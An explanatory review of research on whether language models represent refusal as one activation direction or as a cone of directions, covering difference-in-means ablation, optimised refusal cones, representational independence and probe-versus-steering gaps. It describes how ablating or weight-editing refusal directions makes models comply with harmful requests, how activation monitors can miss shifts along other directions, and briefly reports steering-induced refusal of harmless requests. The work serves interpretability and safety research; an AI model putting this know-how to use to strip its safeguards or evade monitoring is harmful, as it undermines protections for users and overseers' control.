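# Whether language models encode refusal, honesty and harmfulness as single directions or as convex cones

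## What it means for a behaviour to be a direction, a subspace or a cone

A large language model turns text into lists of numbers and transforms them in a series of layers. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers that accompany behaviours such as refusing a request, answering honestly or processing a harmful instruction. The simplest account is that each behaviour corresponds to one direction in the space of these numbers, while a rival account replaces the direction with a convex cone, the wedge-shaped region enclosed by several directions. Much safety work relies on the simple account, because one direction is then enough to strengthen, suppress or monitor a behaviour. If the behaviour is a wide cone, one direction may miss part of it.

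### Activations and the refusal direction

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token (a word or a piece of one) a transformer holds a vector of numbers, several thousand of them in the models below, and revises it at every layer. The vector at one layer for one token is an *activation*. A layer adds to the vector it receives and does not overwrite it, and the running total is the *residual stream*:

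$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell), \qquad h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}).$$

The attention part (Attn) brings in information from other tokens, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector on its own. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, that the activation at any layer is the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have contributed. They note that no operation in the residual stream singles out individual coordinates, so a concept could lie along any direction and need not line up with a single coordinate. An experimenter can also add a vector from outside, and later layers will process it like any other contribution.

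Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used exactly this opening, and their result is the starting point for the whole dispute. They ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each set, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is the *difference-in-means* vector:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}.$$

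They computed one such vector for every layer and for every token position between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer. From these candidates they kept the vector that performed best on held-out prompts under two interventions. One is *additive steering*, which pushes activations along the vector with some strength $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha r.$$

The other is *directional ablation*, which removes from every activation its component along the unit vector $\hat r = r/\lVert r \rVert$:

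$$h' = h - \hat r \hat r^{\top} h.$$

Arditi and colleagues applied the addition at one layer, with $\alpha = 1$, and the ablation at all layers and all token positions.

The pattern held in 13 open models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. After ablation, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions began to comply. After addition, they refused harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list three benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga can be dangerous. Editing the models' weights made the ablation permanent. The edited Qwen 7B complied with 79.2 per cent of 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench test. The edited Llama-2 7B complied with 22.6 per cent under its default system prompt and 79.9 per cent without one. In the largest model of each family, scores on MMLU, an exam benchmark of general knowledge, moved by at most 1.4 points, but accuracy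 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell consistently.

Arditi and colleagues describe the direction as both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Their experiments support a narrower reading, which they come close to in their discussion of limits when they call the work an "existence proof" that such a direction can be found. A search that keeps the best of many candidates shows that one vector works, but leaves open whether the others, or vectors outside the search, would work too. Barez and colleagues likewise argue that a direction which steers refusal need not be its only representation or a complete one. It is also unclear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues allow that it may be "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself, and later work by Zhao and colleagues, which *Minionese* (2026) summarises, extracted separate directions for harmfulness and refusal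 at different token positions.

### Probes and the linear representation hypothesis

Steering changes a model. To detect a property without changing anything, researchers train a *probe*, usually a linear classifier on activations:

$$\hat y = \sigma(w^{\top} h + b).$$

The vector $w$ and threshold $b$ are learned from labelled examples, and $\sigma$ converts the score to a probability. A linear probe can succeed only if a flat boundary separates activations that have the property from those that lack it.

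Both techniques rest on the *linear representation hypothesis*, which says, roughly, that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 447 new papers using the term in 2025, against two in 2022, and found that a large share of the literature assumes the hypothesis to justify a method. The survey distinguishes a strong version, in which all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak version, in which some are.

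The strong version is false as a general law, because some recurrent networks encode a token's position in concentric layers, and transformers arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version cannot be falsified, because it claims only that some features are linear, and finding a nonlinear one doesn't contradict that. Lee and colleagues therefore propose that any such claim should name one model, one location in it, one feature and one set of inputs. The choice of feature can greatly affect the result. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99 per cent.

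The survey also separates the formation of a representation from its use. A probe can show that a feature is linearly readable from the activations, but showing that the model's later computation depends on that feature requires an intervention. Results about refusal directions often mix formation and use.

Barez and colleagues write the strong linear representation hypothesis as $h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$, where each $\phi_i$ is a feature direction and $\alpha_i$ is its strength on the input $x$. If one behaviour has several of these directions and their strengths cannot be negative, the possible sums form a cone. A cone is therefore compatible with linearity in a way that a circle is not. The dispute is over how many directions a behaviour needs and how they combine.

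### Rays, subspaces and cones on a sheet of paper

Two arrows drawn from the origin on a sheet of paper are enough to show the geometry. The first, $u = (1,0)$, points right, and the second, $v = (1,1)$, points up and to the right at 45 degrees.

The multiples $tu$ with $t \ge 0$ form a *ray*, which starts at the origin and runs right forever. If $t$ can also be negative, they form a *line*. The *subspace* spanned by $u$ and $v$ contains every combination $au + bv$, with coefficients of either sign, and for these two arrows it is the whole sheet. A *half-space* is everything on one side of a flat boundary through the origin, or all $x$ with $w^{\top}x \ge 0$ for some fixed $w$. If $w = u$, it is the right half of the sheet.

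The *conic hull* of the two arrows is the set of combinations $au + bv$ in which neither $a$ nor $b$ is negative. It forms the 45-degree wedge between the arrows. The point $(3,1)$ lies inside the wedge because it equals $2u + v$, while $(1,2)$ equals $-u + 2v$ and so lies outside it, though still in the subspace. The conic hull of any finite set of vectors is called a *polyhedral cone*. A single ray is also a polyhedral cone, so the one-direction account describes the narrowest possible cone.

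Adding a third arrow at $(2,1)$ does not change the wedge, because that arrow is $u + v$, a mixture of the first two. An *extreme ray* is one that no mixture of the cone's other rays can produce. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization through Cone Collapse* (2025) likens extreme rays to the corners of the cone. The wedge has two, along $u$ and $v$. If a behaviour is a cone, its extreme rays are the natural candidates for its components, such as distinct grounds for refusing.

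For that reading the cone must be *pointed*, meaning that it never contains both a non-zero vector and its negative. The wedge is pointed, but the right half of the sheet is not, because it contains the vertical axis in both directions. Kumar, Sindhwani and Kambadur (2012), in *Fast Conical Hull Algorithms for Near-separable Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, cite the standard theorem that a pointed cone with finitely many generators has exactly one set of extreme rays and is the conic hull of those rays. Without pointedness the components are arbitrary. For example, up, down and right generate the right half of the sheet, and so do up, down and $(1,7)$. Even for a pointed cone, whether the extreme rays can be identified from a data set depends on separability, the condition that each of them appears unmixed among the data points.

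A cone's dimension can differ from its number of extreme rays. NC State's *Lecture 2 Preliminaries and Convex Cone* (2020) gives the standard definition of a polyhedron's dimension as that of the smallest flat space containing it. A pointed two-dimensional cone always has two extreme rays, so the numbers agree, but in three dimensions they need not. A pyramid with its tip at the origin, extended forever, has four extreme rays if its cross-section is a square and forty if the cross-section has forty sides, but its dimension is three either way. A round cone has infinitely many extreme rays and is not polyhedral. Finding that refusal-related activations span three dimensions would therefore leave open whether refusal has three components or forty. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) searches for refusal cones that consist of the non-negative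 combinations of $N$ mutually perpendicular vectors, so both numbers are $N$ by construction.

Subspace claims need separate handling because a subspace that contains $r$ also contains $-r$. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) identifies a multi-dimensional refusal subspace in Qwen models and evaluates it by ablation. Ablation suits a subspace because the formula gives the same result for $\hat r$ and $-\hat r$. Addition is less suitable because its effect can depend on the sign. If adding $r$ makes a model refuse and adding $-r$ makes it comply, then no subspace containing $r$ can consist entirely of vectors that induce refusal, though a cone might.

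### Three claims that share the word "cone"

Someone who reports that a behaviour "is a cone" may mean any of three things. The *cone of activations* is the cone filled by the activations that belong to the behaviour, measured from a reference point such as the harmless average. The *cone of steering vectors* is a cone in which every vector produces the behaviour when added and removes it when ablated. The *detection region* is the set of activations that a detector flags, and its shape depends on the detector's design. One linear probe flags a half-space. Several probes that must all agree flag an intersection of half-spaces, which is a polyhedral cone if every boundary passes through the origin.

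The wedge on the sheet of paper is enough to show how these differ. Suppose a model has two-dimensional activations and refuses whenever the first coordinate is at least 1. The second coordinate measures how technical the request is and has no effect on refusal. Harmless prompts sit at the origin. Refused prompts are spread across the part of the wedge between $u = (1,0)$ and $v = (1,1)$ where the first coordinate is at least 1.

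The wedge is a cone of activations by construction, with $u$ and $v$ as its extreme rays. Adding any sufficiently long vector in the wedge also moves a harmless prompt past the threshold. But a refused prompt at $(3,0)$ has component $(1.5, 1.5)$ along $v$, so ablating $v$ leaves $(1.5, -1.5)$. The first coordinate is still above 1, so the model still refuses. The wedge is therefore not a cone of steering vectors, because it contains $v$ and ablating $v$ does not remove the behaviour.

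Detection doesn't settle the matter, because a single probe and a wedge-shaped detector both classify these prompts perfectly. A probe that checks whether the first coordinate is at least 1 flags every refused prompt and no harmless one, but it flags half of the sheet, including points such as $(2,-5)$ where no prompt lands. A detector that flags only the wedge, excluding the origin, is equally accurate. It would use two probes, one testing whether the second coordinate is at least zero and the other whether the first is at least as large as the second. Both probe vectors belong to the wedge's dual cone, the set of vectors whose inner product with every point of the wedge is zero or more.

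Real models show the same gap between detecting and steering, and the algebra of probes explains part of it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied a family of directions

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu,$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference in means, $\Sigma_W$ describes how widely examples of the same class scatter, and $I$ is the identity matrix. When $\lambda$ is very large, $w_\lambda$ is simply the difference-in-means direction. As $\lambda$ shrinks, the formula discounts directions in which each class scatters widely, since a large gap between averages is little help to a classifier if the two groups overlap. Take $\Delta\mu = (1,1)$ with a scatter (variance) of 1 along the first coordinate and 9 along the second. At $\lambda = 0$ the best separating direction is proportional to $(1, 1/9)$, about 39 degrees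 away from the difference in means.

Sadeghi and Becker then tested which directions in this family worked best for probing and which for steering, in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared steering effects at equal disturbance to the model's predictions on neutral text, so that no direction could do better just by being applied more strongly. In every model, the best direction for probing truthfulness or sentiment was not the best for steering it. Steering worked better with directions nearer the difference in means, and this pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exact best direction for steering was less consistent, varying with the texts and the layer.

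In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), probes for the values a text emphasises worked reasonably well in Llama-3.1-8B, but the probe directions were no closer to the directions that steered those values than expected by chance. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports a direction that separates hallucinated from real content without error. The direction that changes the behaviour, which is a refusal direction, separates them poorly, scoring about 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For output format, one direction both detected and changed the behaviour. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that steering along hallucination probes had a success rate of zero across architectures and scales. These comparisons are between directions and do not test for a cone, but they show that a shape found with one kind of evidence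 cannot be assumed to hold for another. A set of good probe directions has to be tested by steering before it can be treated as a set of steering vectors.

### What a single vector can miss

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate difference-in-means direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including hate speech, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions too incomplete to answer. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another (1 means identical, 0 perpendicular), and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Yet adding any one of them had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, including on harmless requests. The choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal.

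On that evidence, one vector is enough to make a model refuse more, but removing refusal was harder. When Joad and colleagues ablated the direction for safety refusals, those refusals fell sharply, but the model still declined roughly 30 to 50 per cent of incomplete, indeterminate, unsupported and humanising requests (humanising requests treat the model as a person). A direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds of request suppressed refusal broadly, so a single vector may be enough to remove refusal too if it is computed from sufficiently varied prompts.

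Monitoring is more likely to fail when categories have different directions. If two categories' directions have a cosine of 0.4, a monitor that measures activations along one direction picks up only 40 per cent of the length of a shift along the other. Whether that is enough to trigger an alarm depends on how noisy the activations are. If the cone were wider, with nearly perpendicular edges, a monitor on one edge would pick up almost none of a shift along another.

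## Searching for cones of refusal vectors

Arditi and colleagues picked their refusal direction from a list of difference-in-means vectors. Wollschläger and colleagues instead started from a random vector and adjusted it in small steps until adding it made a model refuse and ablating it made the model comply. They then looked for whole cones of such vectors. They therefore measured a cone of steering vectors, which gives us little information about where activations lie when a model refuses.

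### Optimising a single direction

Wollschläger and colleagues require two properties of a refusal direction $r$. *Monotonic scaling* means that adding $\alpha r$ to the activations makes the probability of refusal rise steadily with $\alpha$. *Surgical ablation* means that removing the direction makes the model answer harmful prompts it used to refuse, but doesn't change its behaviour on harmless prompts. These properties are roughly the sufficiency and necessity that Arditi and colleagues claimed for their direction, plus a limit on side effects.

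The search turns these requirements into a loss, a number that it tries to make small:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = \lambda_{\text{abl}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{abl}}(r) + \lambda_{\text{add}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{add}}(r) + \lambda_{\text{ret}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ret}}(r).$$

The ablation term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{abl}}$ is large if the model, with $r$ ablated, still gives a low probability to a compliant answer to a harmful prompt. The addition term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{add}}$ is large if the model, with $r$ added, gives a low probability to refusing a harmless prompt. The retention term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ret}}$ measures how much ablating $r$ changes the model's predictions on harmless prompts. The three weights $\lambda$ set the balance between these terms. The optimization changes only $r$ and leaves the model's parameters fixed. Only the prompts and target texts are specific to refusal, and *From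 Directions to Cones* (Yu, Bulusu and colleagues, 2025) extended the framework to truthfulness.

The ablation and addition terms are not interchangeable. In Llama 3 8B, ablating a direction optimised without the ablation term had a success rate of only 20 per cent, compared with more than 80 per cent when both terms had reasonable weight. A vector can evidently induce refusal well but remove it poorly, so any claim about "refusal directions" needs to include which test they passed.

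The experiments covered seven chat models: Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters), Llama 3 (8 billion) and Qwen 2.5 (1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion). Ablating the optimised directions removed refusal about as well as ablating the difference in means. Success rates on JailbreakBench's harmful requests, as graded by a separate model, ranged from 53 to 80 per cent for both. Subtraction, which the search had not optimised for, worked slightly better with the optimised directions, averaging 70 per cent success against 66 for the difference in means.

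The clearer gain was in side effects. Wollschläger and colleagues compared the two kinds of direction on TruthfulQA, where Arditi and colleagues had seen scores fall:

| Model | No intervention | Difference in means ablated | Optimised direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 42.9 | 44.0 |
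| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 |

The optimised direction did less damage in every model, and the loss was 40 per cent smaller on average. The improvement was large in Qwen 2.5 14B and close to zero in Qwen 2.5 3B. In the six models with a full breakdown, the optimised direction changed scores on TruthfulQA and three other benchmarks less in 20 of 24 comparisons.

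This already weakens the reading that the difference in means is the only refusal direction. That vector averages over everything that separates harmful from harmless prompts, so removing it apparently also removes some things that refusal doesn't need. Other vectors also work, at least one of them with fewer side effects, but this doesn't show how they are arranged.

### From one vector to a cone

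To look for a cone, Wollschläger and colleagues optimised $N$ vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ together. The vectors have length one and stand at right angles to each other (they form an *orthonormal basis*), and the cone consists of their non-negative combinations:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\} \setminus \{0\}.$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the amount of the $i$-th basis vector in the mixture, not a loss weight. The amounts can't be negative, because negative amounts could introduce effects that oppose refusal. The basis vectors must be orthogonal because the search could otherwise return $N$ near-copies of one good vector as the basis.

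Every direction in the cone should have both refusal properties. There are infinitely many, so the search tests a random sample at each step and adds the basis vectors themselves:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cone}} = \mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\mathcal{L}(r)\big] + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(b_i).$$

The second part includes the basis vectors because they lie on the cone's boundary and tend to fail before directions in the interior do. Including them made the search more stable and improved the performance of the worst directions.

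To sample evenly across all angles in the cone, Wollschläger and colleagues drew a vector $s$ uniformly from the unit vectors with no negative coordinates and set $r = \sum_i s_i b_i$, where the $b_i$ are the basis vectors. Mixing the basis vectors using random weights that add up to one, then rescaling the result to length one, would crowd the samples towards the basis vectors. The paper doesn't quantify this bias, but it can be calculated from the geometry. With two basis vectors, directions next to either of them would come up twice as densely as directions in the middle. With $N$ basis vectors, the ratio is $N^{N/2}$, or about 56 when $N = 5$.

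Because the samples cover the cone evenly, the typical sample from a large cone is a blend of several basis vectors. In a two-dimensional cone, two thirds of samples fall within 30 degrees of a basis vector, but in a five-dimensional cone only about 13 per cent do (again a calculation from the geometry, not a figure from the paper). A good median is therefore weak evidence about the basis vectors, and the worst samples are more informative.

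### How many dimensions worked

Wollschläger and colleagues trained cones of increasing dimension in each of seven models, then sampled 256 directions from each cone and ablated them one at a time on harmful requests. They report refusal cones of up to five dimensions in all seven models.

The reported limit of "up to five" dimensions needs qualifying, because a five-dimensional cone in these results may be one in which most directions, but not all, remove refusal. The results are given as spreads of success rates, with no fixed threshold for counting a direction as a failure. The selection rule was also lenient. From the last part of training, the researchers preferred a basis in which every basis vector worked, but if there was none, they kept the basis whose samples worked best.

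Within the Qwen 2.5 family, the weakest directions in the cone became markedly less effective as its dimension rose, at every model size. The decline was faster in small models, which Wollschläger and colleagues take as a sign that larger models support cones of higher dimension. They suggest that a wider residual stream (5,120 numbers per token in the 14-billion-parameter model, 1,536 in the smallest) leaves more room for distinct perpendicular directions. But even 1,536 dimensions have ample space for five perpendicular vectors, so width alone can't explain the difference. More of those vectors would also have to affect refusal in larger models, and results from four sizes of one model family can't show why they do.

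Some of the decline may come from the shape of the cone. In an $N$-dimensional cone with perpendicular edges, each edge lies at an angle of $\arccos(1/\sqrt{N})$ from the central direction, which is 45 degrees for two dimensions and 63 degrees for five. The edges move further from the center as dimensions are added, so if directions near the center work best, the worst samples will perform worse whether or not the model has further refusal mechanisms.

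Inducing refusal was much easier than removing it. When Wollschläger and colleagues added directions from the Qwen cones to activations on harmless prompts, nearly all the directions produced refusals, even those from high-dimensional cones. A refusal cone therefore appears large if its vectors only have to induce refusal when added. It is smaller under the full definition, which also requires that ablating each vector removes refusal.

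Wollschläger and colleagues examined Gemma 2 2B most closely, and found that performance held for cones of up to four dimensions and dropped clearly at five. They then asked whether the directions in its cone work differently or are several ways of producing the same effect. They sampled directions from the cone, ablated each in turn and kept the best result for each prompt. As a control, they used the single optimised direction and generated the same number of answers, with random variation in the wording. With few attempts, varying the direction worked better than varying the wording, so ablating one direction succeeded on some prompts where ablating another had failed. With many attempts, random variation in the wording worked just as well.

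The best-per-prompt success rate also rose with the dimension of the cone, until it levelled off at four. Wollschläger and colleagues take this to mean that the model supports no more than four dimensions. Their evidence is that the algorithm found no fifth vector that kept the cone intact, but the search could equally have missed one, because gradient searches can get stuck. A plateau in one small model is also weak evidence for the number of refusal mechanisms.

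In a partial replication, Winninger re-ran the cone search on Qwen 2.5 7B and three models from the newer Qwen 3 family. Going from one dimension to five raised success rates by at most 11 percentage points, and on Qwen 3 8B the rate reached only 34 per cent.

### Perpendicular is not independent

Perpendicular basis vectors invite the thought that each controls a separate mechanism. The algebra seems to agree. If $r^{\top}v = 0$, then removing $v$ from an activation $h$ leaves its component along $r$ untouched:

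$$r^{\top}(h - v v^{\top} h) = r^{\top}h.$$

That is true only at the point of intervention. Later layers read the altered activation and may write something different into the residual stream. Suppose a later layer measures the component along $v$ and, if it is positive, adds the same amount along $r$. An activation $3v + r$ then leaves that layer as $3v + 4r$. If an experimenter ablates $v$ first, the layer receives only $r$, adds nothing, and outputs $r$. Ablating $v$ has reduced the component along $r$ from 4 to 1, even though the two directions are perpendicular.

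Refusal directions in real models can affect each other even when they are perpendicular. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means. They then ablated one of the two and tracked the other through the layers on 128 harmful instructions, using its cosine similarity with the activation at the last token. Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers. The interaction also appeared in other models, which were tested on a different set of harmful requests.

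They therefore proposed a stricter condition, *representational independence*. Write $h_\ell$ for the activation at layer $\ell$ in a normal run and $h_\ell^{-v}$ for the activation at the same layer when $v$ has been ablated throughout. Directions $r$ and $v$ are representationally independent over a set of layers if, at every one of them,

$$\cos(h_\ell, r) = \cos(h_\ell^{-v}, r) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(h_\ell, v) = \cos(h_\ell^{-r}, v).$$

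The condition is that ablating one direction must not change how strongly the other is present, at that layer or any later one. The toy example fails this condition because ablating $v$ stops a later layer from strengthening $r$.

To find such directions, Wollschläger and colleagues added a fourth term to the loss, which penalises squared differences between these cosines. The resulting independence is approximate and concerns only ablation on harmful prompts. The penalty excludes the last layers, where it constrained the model's output too much.

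In Gemma 2 2B, the search found a direction that removes refusal and barely interacts with the difference in means. It then found more, each approximately independent of the difference in means and of all the directions before it. All of them worked far better than random vectors, but the later ones were less effective. Either each new constraint makes the search harder, or the model has only a few independent directions. Results also varied a good deal between runs, and the researchers kept the best of several candidates at each step.

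Ablating these directions together in Gemma 2 2B raised success with each direction added. Ablating four worked better than ablating the difference in means, and adding more directions raised success only slightly. Ablating several difference-in-means vectors from different layers brought no improvement. If the independent directions all acted on one mechanism, removing the second and third should have added little. This is better evidence than the cones that refusal has several components, but it comes from one model with two billion parameters, and the experiment does not identify what each component does.

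*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) addresses the warning that an angle between two directions doesn't establish independence under intervention. In Gemma 2 9B, it computes one direction from harmful requests and another from self-referential ones, and the two lie about 75 degrees apart. It then ablates individual features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many components, only a few of which are active at once. Removing features aligned with each direction selectively reduced refusals of the corresponding type of request, so the two directions differ in function as well as in geometry.

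Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on their 11 kinds of refusal and found a core of features active across many of them, along with features specific to a style or subject. On this picture, refusal is neither clearly one mechanism nor clearly several, and a method that rewards directions for being independent will tend to find the features that differ and miss the shared core.

### Directions left behind by safety training

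In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) also concluded that refusal involves many directions. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse a range of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training, and examined how the training moved its activations, rather than searching for vectors that control behaviour. The training reduced the average score for harmful answers to jailbreaks from 0.65 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

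At each layer, Pan and colleagues fitted a linear map from old activations to new ones, $h_{\text{new}} \approx W h_{\text{old}} + b$. If training had changed nothing, $W$ would be the identity matrix $I$, so $W - I$ describes the change. A singular value decomposition splits this change into perpendicular directions in order of size. They call the largest the dominant component.

The number of directions that mattered depended on the layer and the kind of training, so any count of refusal's dimensions has to be given for a specific layer. After supervised fine-tuning, a single direction accounted for the change in each of the first ten layers. The number then rose to a peak around layer 20 and returned to one at the last layer. With direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, the number kept rising through the last layer.

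The dominant component behaved like a refusal direction. In later layers it predicted refusal about as well as a trained probe, and removing it at layer 25 eliminated the fine-tuned model's ability to refuse. Other components also predicted refusal. In earlier layers, the best single predictor among the first 100 components was nearly as accurate as the probe, even though the components were nearly perpendicular to the probe. Pan and colleagues conclude that a probe direction combines several safety features.

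To interpret the smaller components, they traced which words in a prompt activated each one and how much it contributed to the dominant component in later layers. At layer 14, the largest component responded to harmful subject matter and contributed strongly to the later dominant component. Another responded to words such as "imagine" and "hypothetical" and counteracted the dominant component, making refusal less likely. A third responded to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play jailbreaks, and weakly promoted refusal. A fourth responded to prompts that set up an imaginary scene and dictate a cheerful opening for the answer. Removing this fourth component left the model unable to refuse one family of jailbreaks but did not change how it handled the others.

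The components also interact. When Pan and colleagues suppressed most of the smaller components and left the dominant one alone, refusal still fell. The experiments with perpendicular vectors in Gemma likewise showed that a direction can influence refusal by changing later layers' output along another direction.

Wollschläger and colleagues cite this work as concurrent support for their independent directions, and it does support the view that one vector doesn't capture everything. It is weaker evidence for a cone, because every edge of a cone of refusal vectors must promote refusal, and the component for fictional framing suppresses it. Singular vectors also have no natural sign, so the decomposition fits a subspace as well as a cone, and they are perpendicular by construction, regardless of the model. The method also can't detect features that existed before the safety training and didn't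 change, which may include the recognition of toxic content. Pan and colleagues' results suggest one main direction, with others that add to it or counteract it, rather than several equal edges.

### A cone that fits inside

The search is for a cone of a prescribed shape that fits inside the set of working directions. Many such cones may fit, so the search can't show that the basis vectors of a refusal cone are the components of refusal.

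A two-dimensional example shows why. Suppose the working directions in a plane fill a wedge from 0 to 120 degrees. Perpendicular pairs at 0 and 90 degrees, 15 and 105, and 30 and 120 all fit inside it. The search could return any of these pairs, depending on its random start, but never both edges of the wedge, because those are 120 degrees apart and the directions it returns must be perpendicular. If the working directions instead fill only the 45-degree wedge between $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, no perpendicular pair fits, so the search would find no two-dimensional cone, although the wedge is one. The reported dimension therefore depends on how wide the working region is as well as how many dimensions it has.

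The search also can't determine how many edges the region of working directions has. An orthogonal cone in three dimensions has three edges, so the search would return three even if the region were a pyramid with forty sides, as long as the pyramid were wide enough to contain such a cone. To locate a true edge, an experimenter would have to show that directions just beyond it stop working, but these experiments only sample directions inside the cone that the search returns.

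Behaviour may not determine even a single vector. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the argument for additive steering. To a first approximation, adding a vector $v$ at some layer changes the model's output by $Jv$, where the matrix $J$ records how sensitive the output is to each coordinate of the activation. Two vectors have the same effect whenever

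$$J(v' - v) = 0.$$

If $J$ has rank $k$ and activations have $d$ coordinates, the vectors with the same effect as $v$ form a flat set of dimension $d - k$. When $k$ is smaller than $d$, infinitely many vectors fit the same behavioural evidence. The retention term in the refusal search and the requirement that ablation also work will rule out some of these vectors, but are not guaranteed to leave only one.

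Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that their target texts create a further difficulty. They optimised all their directions towards the same target answers and refusals, which may keep the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms. The same models generated these targets under difference-in-means steering, so even a direction perpendicular to the difference in means was trained to reproduce the effects of that steering. The researchers suggest more varied targets, or a training signal from a judge that scores whole answers. They also accept that models may contain other regions that control refusal, so five dimensions is not an upper limit.

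It is also not a safe lower limit on the number of mechanisms. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) found that one dimension is enough to control safety refusals and that several distinct directions do so about equally well. A model with a single underlying refusal direction could also produce that pattern.

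## How one direction can look like a cone

A model with only one refusal direction can yield a cone of working refusal vectors. Suppose that whether a model refuses depends on a single number, the component $d^{\top}h$ of an activation $h$ along a unit vector $d$, called the *readout*, and that the model refuses when this number passes a threshold. Any vector with a nonzero component along $d$ will affect refusal to some degree, and many mutually perpendicular vectors can have such a component. Showing that refusal has several components requires ruling out this null hypothesis. Wollschläger and colleagues do not work out its consequences, which follow from elementary geometry.

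### A cone around a single readout

Take $N$ perpendicular unit vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$, placed symmetrically around the readout so that their normalised sum is $d$:

$$d = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} b_i .$$

Any vector in their cone has the form $r = \sum_i \lambda_i b_i$ with no negative $\lambda_i$. Its cosine with the readout is

$$\cos(r,d) = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sqrt N\,\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}} .$$

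The sum $\sum_i \lambda_i$ is never smaller than $\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$, because squaring it gives the sum of squares plus cross terms that cannot be negative. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is never more than $\sqrt N$ times as large. Therefore

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt N} \;\le\; \cos(r,d) \;\le\; 1 .$$

The lower limit holds at the edges, where $r$ is one of the $b_i$, and the upper limit holds at the centre, where $r$ points along $d$. Steering along any vector in the cone therefore raises the readout. With $N=5$ the smallest cosine is 0.447, so steering along an edge takes $1/0.447 \approx 2.24$ times the strength needed at the centre.

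Ablation penalises the edges more heavily. Removing a unit vector $\hat r$ from an activation changes the readout to

$$d^{\top}h' = d^{\top}h - (d^{\top}\hat r)(\hat r^{\top}h).$$

If the activation lies along $d$, the share removed is $\cos^2(r,d)$. At an edge that is $1/N$, or 20 per cent when $N=5$.

| Dimension of the cone | Cosine of an edge with $d$ | Strength needed at an edge | Share of readout removed at an edge | Average share removed over the cone |
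|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.707 | 1.41 times | 50% | 82% |
| 3 | 0.577 | 1.73 times | 33% | 76% |
| 4 | 0.500 | 2.00 times | 25% | 73% |
| 5 | 0.447 | 2.24 times | 20% | 71% |

The last column assumes directions are drawn evenly from the cone, as in the refusal search. As dimensions are added, the average changes little, but results at the cone's edges quickly get worse.

Real activations do not lie exactly along $d$, and this gives a single edge some room. In the five-dimensional case an edge is $0.447\,d + 0.894\,u$, where $u$ is perpendicular to $d$. If an activation happens to have twice as much of $u$ as of $d$, ablating that edge removes the entire readout. But the perpendicular parts of the $N$ edges cancel out, so the others must do worse. Adding up what each edge removes gives

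$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} (d^{\top}b_i)(b_i^{\top}h) = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} b_i^{\top}h = d^{\top}h .$$

At the point of intervention, the edges therefore remove an average of exactly $1/N$ of the readout on every activation. The final reduction may be larger if later layers write less along $d$ when they receive less of it.

### The predictions and the refusal results

If there is one readout, vectors near the centre of a cone should work best and those near the edges should fail first. The failures should be worse under ablation than under addition. The normalised sum of several working vectors should also work, usually better than the individual vectors.

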